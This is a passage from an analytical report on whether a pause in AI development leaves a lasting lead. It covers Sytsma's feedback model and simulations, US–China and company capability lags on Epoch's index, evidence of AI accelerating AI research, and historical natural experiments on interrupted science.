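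Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratio is squared each time a gap doubles. At q = 0.7 a gap doubles about once a year, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after about one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three.

### When hardware runs short

A successful leader may want to run more AI than its chips and power stations allow. Its deployment then depends on its hardware, so it gains less from better technology until it has built more. But it also has more income to build with. Higher income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and the experience gained improves the technology. With h in place of z, the same method gives

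(q − s₁)(q − s₃ − μ) = βμ

If s₁ and s₃ + μ are both negative, the gap grows when βμ exceeds s₁(s₃ + μ). So a bottleneck does not always help the follower, because the richer side can afford to remove it sooner.

The next table applies both equations to Sytsma's cases, assuming that investment responds quickly.

| Case | βρ | s₁s₂ | Logarithm of the gap, ample hardware | Logarithm of the gap, scarce hardware |
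|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Halves every 3.9 years | Halves every 3.1 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Doubles every 5.2 years | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Doubles every year | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Doubles every 4.9 years | Hardware stays ample |

A lead compounds much more slowly when hardware is scarce. A leader that starts 28 per cent ahead in everything would reach a hundredfold lead in income after about three years with unlimited hardware, but after about 12 and a half years if hardware were scarce throughout. In the "stable gap" case, scarce hardware stops the lead from growing, but the lead fades so slowly that most of it remains after 20 years.

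Sytsma's Substack summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate that a follower can catch up in models but not in deployment or infrastructure.

### Results of the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which its advantages in technology, deployment and hardware grew at random rates. Investment responded either quickly or slowly. Sytsma ran each of the eight combinations of head start and investment speed 500 times, for a total of 4,000 runs, each covering 20 years.

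These head starts differ from calendar lags. At a mid-range rate of 0.5 a year, a six-month head start puts the leader 28 per cent ahead in each respect. These head starts also give the leader a bigger advantage than a pause would, because a paused developer can keep deploying its models and building data centres.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, slow investment |
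|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In Sytsma's model, the lead grows by itself in about 79 per cent of runs, whether the head start was three months or two years. A longer head start only makes the gap larger by year 20. The feedback makes a lead permanent in this model, so shortening a pause would not prevent a permanent lead.

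If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year. But in 28 per cent of all runs the lead grows without reaching a hundredfold, and in these runs the leader's income after 20 years is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

Positive self-feedback in technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two. Given the range for s₁, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had positive self-feedback. On that estimate, roughly 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Runs with positive self-feedback took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others took longer.

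The equations treat both rivals alike, so if leads grow by themselves, whichever rival is ahead when a pause ends will pull away. If neither side learns from the other, a leader that is six months ahead would pull away again after a five-month pause, but its rival would pull away after a seven-month pause. The surgical pause, which would leave the leader 53 minutes ahead, would in theory still succeed. But if capability doubled every year before the feedback began, that lead would take about 22 years to become a hundredfold lead in technology, even with s₁ at 0.5. The model has no chance events, and one lucky breakthrough by the rival could reverse such a small lead.

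### Intervening early or late

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits the markets in which the leader can deploy its AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

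| Policy | Strength | With positive self-feedback in technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When medium denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years with positive self-feedback and 4.9 years without it. Acting before the gap reached fivefold worked better. With positive self-feedback, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early enough.

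Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. That fits the runs with positive self-feedback better than the other runs. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points and succeeded three times as often as weak denial, though these percentages come from only about 80 simulations.

The weak results against positive self-feedback also depend on the assumed size of the policy. Medium denial lowers s₁ by 0.04. Since s₁ can be as high as 0.5, this brings only about 8 per cent of the positive values below zero. A strong policy lowers s₁ by 0.06, which brings 12 per cent below zero. These shares are close to the success rates in the table. A policy that halved s₁ might slow the leader much more effectively.

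### How much the ranges decide

The 79 per cent figure is weak evidence of how likely a lead is to grow in reality, because it follows almost entirely from the ranges. Sytsma drew every value in a range with equal probability. Since s₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, it is positive in 62.5 per cent of draws, and the lead grows in all of those.

In the remaining 37.5 per cent of draws, with ample hardware, the lead grows if βρ is greater than s₁s₂. On average, βρ is 0.25 and s₁s₂ is 0.034, and the condition holds in 86 per cent of these draws. Combining the two groups gives 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.86, so the lead grows in about 95 per cent of all draws with ample hardware. This share can be calculated without running a simulation.

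With scarce hardware and fast investment, the second condition holds less often because μ is never above 0.1. It holds in about 47 per cent of the draws with negative s₁, which brings the total to 80 per cent. This total almost exactly matches the simulations, in which hardware often runs short.

The results depend on the range assumed for self-feedback in technology. If it could never be positive, leads would grow in 86 per cent of cases with ample hardware and 47 per cent with scarce hardware. The 86 per cent figure depends on letting β and ρ go up to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for either. The simulations still show which parameters matter most, and that some leads fade even under assumptions that favour growth.

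The upper limit of 0.5 for s₁ is doubtful. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for AI software, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If full automation made the leader's software progress four times as fast, the extra growth would be 3 × 1.4, or 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for technology and that a quarter of the advantage remains after diffusion, which gives 0.53.

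But this number is the rate at which the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's grows. Self-feedback is the rate at which the logarithm of that ratio grows, and the two rates are equal only when the ratio is about 2.7. Extra growth of 0.5 a year multiplies the ratio by 1.65 every year, whereas self-feedback of 0.5 makes the multiplier itself increase. With that self-feedback, if the leader began 65 per cent ahead, the ratio after 20 years would be a number with almost 4,800 digits.

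Such numbers come from the linear equations, in which the strength of each effect doesn't change with the size of the gap. Sytsma notes that if followers catch up faster from further behind, the gap can grow very large but remains finite. Suppose self-feedback starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 each time the natural logarithm of the gap rises by 1. The gap then stops growing when the leader is 7.4 times ahead, however long the pause that gave it the head start.

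Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every job. If human work still matters, extra AI may add less to income, though this could either weaken or strengthen the effect of a gap in deployment. Sytsma concludes in an appendix that a decisive economic advantage could still arise in that case. The model also leaves out alliances, trade in goods, and the possibility that someone loses control of their AI.

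### Is technology's self-feedback positive?

Eth and Davidson measure the strength of software feedback by r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last at r = 3, and 35 per cent more at r = 0.7.

Their estimates of r come from past research by people. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Allowing for improvements in what AI can do, as well as in efficiency, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower r.

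An r above 1 does not by itself make a lead grow, because followers also copy. In the notation used earlier for accelerating growth, b is 1 − 1/r. If two rivals are close together, the logarithm of the gap between them grows at a rate of about bg, where g is their growth rate. If the follower also closes the gap by learning at a rate φ, self-feedback in technology is roughly

s₁ = bg − φ

If r is 1.4, b is 0.29. If software doubles every six months, bg is 0.4 a year. Eth and Davidson expect doubling times of one or two months after full automation, which would make bg 2.4 or 1.2 a year. The follower in the earlier Nelson and Phelps example had a φ of 1, so it would keep closing the gap if software doubled every six months but fall behind if it doubled every one or two months. The threshold is a doubling time of about 2.4 months. If automation also made copying faster, software would have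 to double even more quickly for the follower to fall behind.

There is now evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but are less sure of the cause than of the acceleration.

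Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation.

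According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says coding agents are speeding up AI research, but their performance is uneven. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

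If software had been doubling every six months and progress became twice as fast, software would double every three months. In the example with r at 1.4 and φ at 1, self-feedback would still be slightly negative, at −0.2. If progress became three times as fast, self-feedback would be 0.2. Both figures are probably too high for now, because the formula assumes that AI already does all the research. The value of φ is also only an assumption, so self-feedback could be positive or negative.

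METR measured the speed of one company, but positive self-feedback would require that company to pull away from its rivals. If rivals have comparable AI or can buy access to the leader's, their research speeds up too, much as public discoveries help every company advance in Kokotajlo's correction. The leader gains an advantage from its AI only while that AI is better than what its rivals can use.

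## How far apart AI developers are and whether the lag is changing

How much a leader gains from having better AI depends on how far behind its rivals are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured how far China lags behind the United States. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each day, Epoch calculates how long ago the best US model was at the level of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. American companies built every model that led the index.

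Epoch AI published scores in September 2026 that extend the comparison to August. In the next table, the lag is the time since a US developer first released a model with a higher score.

| Best Chinese model so far | Released | First better US model | Gap to best US model, points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.0 | 13.8 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 (December 2024) | 3.0 | 1.1 months |
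| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 4.2 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.9 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7.6 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 8.2 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

Between the first row and the last, the lag fell from 14 months to under five, but the gap in points grew. The best score rose 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then it has risen 14 points a year. Gaining the same number of points now takes less than half as long, so a shorter lag does not by itself mean China is catching up.

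The lag also depends on the day it is measured. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, 7.1 months behind. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Epoch's average is longer than most of the lags in the table because it includes the days between releases, as the best Chinese model gets older. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 is 5 points wide, equivalent to about four months of progress.

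Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run it, while the leading US models are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure favours open models because Epoch counted one as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated recalculations from resampled test results. The lag would be six months if the open model's actual score had to be higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the current rate.

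### Three per cent, four months and a factor of two

When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 157.3 on the ECI, 3 per cent below the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, gaining the difference takes 4.4 months, which is also how long a US model better than Kimi K3 had been available.

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every 131 days. A lag of 4.4 months is about one doubling, so Claude Fable 5 should be able to complete tasks about twice as long as Kimi K3 can, if Chinese models do as well on practical work as American models with the same test scores.

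The percentage is the least informative of the three because the index's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap in points would be 8 per cent.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index therefore doesn't contradict Epoch on the size of the gap. It put the best US model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, and called the gap "effectively closed". By Epoch's scores, the best Chinese model was about seven months behind in mid-March. The two differ on who has led, because Stanford found that US and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, while no Chinese model has led Epoch's index.

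In April, the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Epoch's scores show a similar lag for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out that month, 8.5 months after GPT-5 had passed its level. But China's best model, Kimi K2.6, had come out four days earlier and was only five months behind.

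### Why public figures probably understate the gap

Many people came to believe that the American lead was gone because of Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put it at zero. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, which agrees with Epoch's scores.

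Some of the enthusiasm for Kimi K3 came from Moonshot's own results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 tests for which Moonshot had published results. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But on Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scores nearly 4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can choose which results to publish, and it can train its models for well-known tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks training for public tests is a plausible reason.

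Saturated tests, on which both models answer nearly every question correctly, also shrink the gap in percentage points without shortening the lag in months.

Unreleased models are a third problem. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but a commenter on *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* says the company already had it in February, and thinks Moonshot releases its models within a couple of weeks of finishing them. Counting Mythos would lengthen the lag at that time from the post's estimate of under two months to about six. In a race where AI speeds up AI research, the model a developer uses internally matters more than the one it sells.

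All three distortions make the Chinese models look closer than they are. The size of the distortions is unknown, and American companies also train for public tests, so one can't correct the published lag by adding a fixed number of months.

### Conflicting reports from the autumn of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimated a lag of two to three months.

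Two months later, however, the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported that the gap between the US and China had widened. According to its article *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), no Chinese model was in the top ten of the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 8 December. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

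Part of this change comes from a change in how the test is weighted. Artificial Analysis now gives 60 per cent of the weight to questions that are not public, and 55 per cent to complex tasks for AI agents, where Chinese models are weaker. The January and December figures are therefore not on the same scale. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best US score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. New American models probably account for most of that increase.

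Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage too. In July Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than its American rivals. In Huxiu's December figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at an average of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.AI, scores 42 at $5.08. If customers leave, Chinese developers will have less money for chips.

### A straight line on the index

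Whether a constant lag in time means a constant gap in capability depends on the growth curve. The best ECI score has risen almost linearly since September 2024. Over roughly the same period, the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, grew exponentially. The index therefore behaves somewhat like a logarithm of task length, rising about 5 points with each doubling. If both trends continue, a follower that stays seven months behind will always be limited to tasks about a third as long as the leader's.

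The latest models scored above Epoch's trend. It predicted a score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which the trend would not have reached until about April 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. If progress were accelerating, one would expect scores at the top of the range like these, and they fit METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before. But the two models were released within weeks of each other, so their scores could also reflect a temporary jump.

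In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a levelling-off curve equally well. They fitted an S-curve to METR's task lengths for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found that growth had peaked on 6 June 2025. On this kind of S-curve, growth peaks halfway to the ceiling, so task length could at most double from its level on that date.

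Newer models have exceeded that limit. The best models of mid-2025 could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person one to two hours, and leading models now often finish tasks that would take a day or more.

The S-curve had seemed to fit well because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in hours, which gives most weight to the few recent models with the longest tasks. METR had fitted the logarithm of task length, which weights early and late models similarly. Measured by errors in hours, the S-curve fitted about 12 times better than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable.

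They also proposed a second model, in which a system's capability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it, unless a new breakthrough starts another curve. Epoch's index rose faster after that date than before. Progress may still level off eventually, but these fits don't reliably indicate when.

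### What Chinese developers get from the United States

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. There is evidence about several of these US channels.

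Ideas spread quickly between AI developers. DeepSeek released its first major reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI introduced the approach, and Lambert notes that many American companies took longer. Epoch's estimates of training compute suggest the same. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 4 points less, but Moonshot trained it with about a sixteenth of the compute. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes compute spent on experiments. Still, such a large difference suggests that Moonshot did not have to rediscover everything OpenAI had learned.

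Distillation probably explains some of the saving. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

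American companies' efforts to block distillation may already have delayed a Chinese model. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a source who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The source is anonymous and the account concerns one model, but it is some of the most direct evidence that a Chinese developer's pace depends on access to American models.

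The other channel is compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this should give it a lead of one to two years. The measured lag is about half that or less, so Chinese developers must be making up the rest in other ways. The post also cites projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if there were no chip smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

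Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in Southeast Asia, because US law has covered chip sales but not remote access. On 19 November the US began requiring licences for large amounts of remote access. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute.

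Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot were 4.4 months behind at every release. With releases every six months, its lag would grow to 10.4 months before the next one and average 7.4 months. With releases every 12 months, its lag would grow to 16.4 months and average 10.4. China's lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released good models in between.

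It is hard to tell how well US export controls have worked so far. When the United States introduced them in October 2022, some experts put its AI lead over China at three years or more. By 2025 the lead was down to months. Critics can conclude that the controls failed. Anthropic replies that without them China would have drawn level or moved ahead, and that the gap narrowed because of loopholes. Both accounts fit the measured lags, and nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls.

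### Could the United States lock in a longer lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could still "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and it described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, governments stop chip smuggling, restrict remote access and block distillation, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the capabilities that American companies release in 2028. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

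Anthropic expects the longer lead to sustain itself because developers need compute to discover better algorithms, and increasingly to run the AI that helps with the research. An advantage in compute therefore leads to an advantage in algorithms. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, will halve in 2027.

Astral Codex Ten expects the same lead, 12 to 24 months, from compute alone. In effect, Chinese developers in Anthropic's first scenario can no longer make up for their shortage of chips.

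In Gan's constant-speed model, the lag at which a follower settles is inversely proportional to the rate of diffusion. The United States would have to cut diffusion by about 40 per cent to lengthen the lag from seven months to 12, and by about 70 per cent to lengthen it to 24. Slowing the follower's own research would have much less effect. In Gan's main example, that research supplies only a fifth of the follower's progress, so removing it would lengthen a seven-month lag to less than nine months. If so, chip controls alone would fall well short of producing a 12-month lag unless they also hindered distillation. Anthropic thinks they would hinder it, because a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

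A lead of this kind would last only as long as the restrictions worked.

Events since May partly support both sides. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months in July, while smuggling and distillation continued. By the end of November, American companies had improved their safeguards and the US government had restricted remote access. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which would be longer than the recent average but short of Anthropic's range. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though this does not make its figures wrong.

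### Companies that started late or stalled

Among Western companies, where export controls are not a factor, only some have caught up. The next table uses Epoch's scores and the same definition of lag, but compares each company with the best model from any company.

| Company | Model | Released | Gap to best model, points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | 2.8 months |
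| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1.1 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 | 6.8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 | 4.6 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 11.7 | 7.8 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 19.2 | 16.3 months |
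| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 12.3 | 9.2 months |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and within about two years it had almost drawn level. It spent heavily to catch up, and Epoch's speculative estimate is that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5. A year later, xAI had fallen six months behind again. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, was nine months behind with its first models. Both companies started several years late but ended up much less than several years behind, because they could begin with what others already knew.

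The French company Mistral kept releasing models, but its lag grew from 3.5 months to more than 16. Its models improved by 15 points in 21 months, while the best model improved by nearly 32. A developer can therefore fall far behind without pausing if its rivals improve faster.

Of the leading developers in these data, Meta comes closest to having paused. Epoch's data include no new Meta model for a year after Llama 4 Maverick. By the day before Muse Spark came out, Meta's lag behind the frontier had reached almost 19 months. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick and left Meta closer to the frontier than it had been a year earlier.

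But Meta did not pause its research. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion to join, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Meta could gain some of the knowledge it needed by hiring from its rivals. Meta's recovery shows that a year without a new model need not leave a lasting gap if the developer keeps working and can pay for talent and chips. A company that stopped improving its models for a year, and perhaps lost revenue and staff, might not recover in the same way.

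No leading developer has paused for long while its rivals continued. Every lag measured so far is a calendar lag behind leaders that kept advancing, so none shows how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month US lead is close to Epoch's figures, but no comparable measurement supports its estimate that China would take a year to catch up. Anthropic's recent delay of at least six weeks is unlikely to provide one. Even if the company had stopped all its research for those six weeks, it would have lost about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, less than the margin of error for a single model.

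## Natural experiments with interrupted research and technology

There has been no long one-sided pause in AI to study, so the best evidence on recovery from interruptions comes from other fields. A single case is weak evidence because a company that falls behind after pausing might have fallen behind anyway, as Mistral did without pausing. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a war or a new law interrupts the work of some groups but spares similar ones. The spared groups show roughly how the interrupted ones would have developed. If a difference between them appears with the event and remains after it ends, the interruption probably caused it.

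Most economists who have used natural experiments to study interrupted research measured output per year, such as papers or patents. This is a rate, whereas a capability gap is a difference in level. A group whose output returns to normal after an interruption therefore remains behind by a fixed delay, while one whose output stays lower keeps falling further behind.

### Stem cells without federal money

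In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed, most of which contained mouse cells. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. The policy did not limit funding from companies, donors or state governments.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a process that switches off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the government restricted only stem cell research. The study counted the new papers each year that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells or 51 on RNA interference, separating American authors from foreign ones. If other countries were simply catching up in biology, the American share should have fallen similarly in both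 fields.

American stem cell research lost ground immediately. In 2001, its output was 51 per cent below the level predicted from the comparison. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 itself it was no longer statistically significant, but with so few founding papers, a moderate shortfall could have gone undetected.

Together, these losses equal nearly three years of normal output over seven years. The Americans returned to roughly their normal pace but did not make up for the missing years. If they had only had their own papers to build on, the delay would have lasted. But foreign scientists also published their results, so Americans could read much of what they had not discovered themselves.

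Output recovered almost completely after 2003 at the 25 leading American research universities, but only partly elsewhere. Furman and colleagues think the leading universities found it easier to raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. International collaboration also helped. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

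Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall loss. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as for RNA interference. Vakili and colleagues give state governments more of the credit, but New Jersey, the first state to pay for research projects, did so only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. State money probably mattered more later. From about 2007, publications rose quickly in the states that had funded the research early and declined in the states that never did.

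This case has a serious weakness as a guide to pauses, because American scientists recovered by finding ways around the restriction before it ended in March 2009. Countries with stricter rules did worse. Vakili and colleagues list ten such countries, including Germany, France and Japan, that together produced 25 per cent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. They also cite interviewees in China, India and Brazil who described American reluctance as a reason to enter the field. Belrose predicted the same reaction to an AI pause.

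### Lost scientists and bombed laboratories

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) used these events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a science department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much output normally varies), while losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations.

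Output recovered from the bombing, but the dismissals did lasting damage. The loss of star scientists did by far the most harm.

In a 2012 draft, Waldinger calls both the dismissals and the bombing temporary shocks. After they ended, universities with enough money rebuilt their laboratories, but they could not bring back scientists whom the Nazis had murdered, and those who had emigrated were now strengthening universities abroad.

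The result for buildings may not apply to all equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's 2021 summary of this work, *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital*, scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less and the reduction persisted, while losing generic equipment had no such lasting effect.

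An AI developer that pauses keeps both its chips and its specialised software, data and internal tools. The chips may sit idle or serve customers, and they lose value as better ones appear, but they are closer to generic equipment because a developer with money can usually buy more. The training software, data and internal tools survive a pause as long as someone maintains them. Researchers are harder to keep. They may leave if they cannot work on the most advanced models, and if they join the rival, the gap widens because the paused developer loses their skills and the rival gains them.

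### Cut off from the best research

A developer can also keep its people and equipment but lose access to others' discoveries. This happened to scientists on both sides in the First World War. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached the Harvard library 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took 100. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept German and Austrian scientists out of many international conferences until 1926.

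*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Because the First World War disrupted everyone's work, the study compared fields that had relied heavily on the other side's best research with fields that had relied on it less. Among the top papers that American biochemists cited before the war, 32 per cent came from future enemy countries, mainly Germany. For American biologists the share was 6 per cent. The estimates imply that after 1914 a field like American biochemistry published 33 per cent fewer papers than it would have if it had relied on this research as little as American biology did.

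Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers from the other side lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. In the fields most dependent on the other side's research, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell almost to zero. Scientists who had been more productive than average before the war also lost far more output than the rest.

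The war might have harmed these fields in some other way. Iaria and colleagues therefore allowed for war deaths and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The results held. A similar pattern appeared within the United States, where no fighting took place, though the statistical evidence there is weaker.

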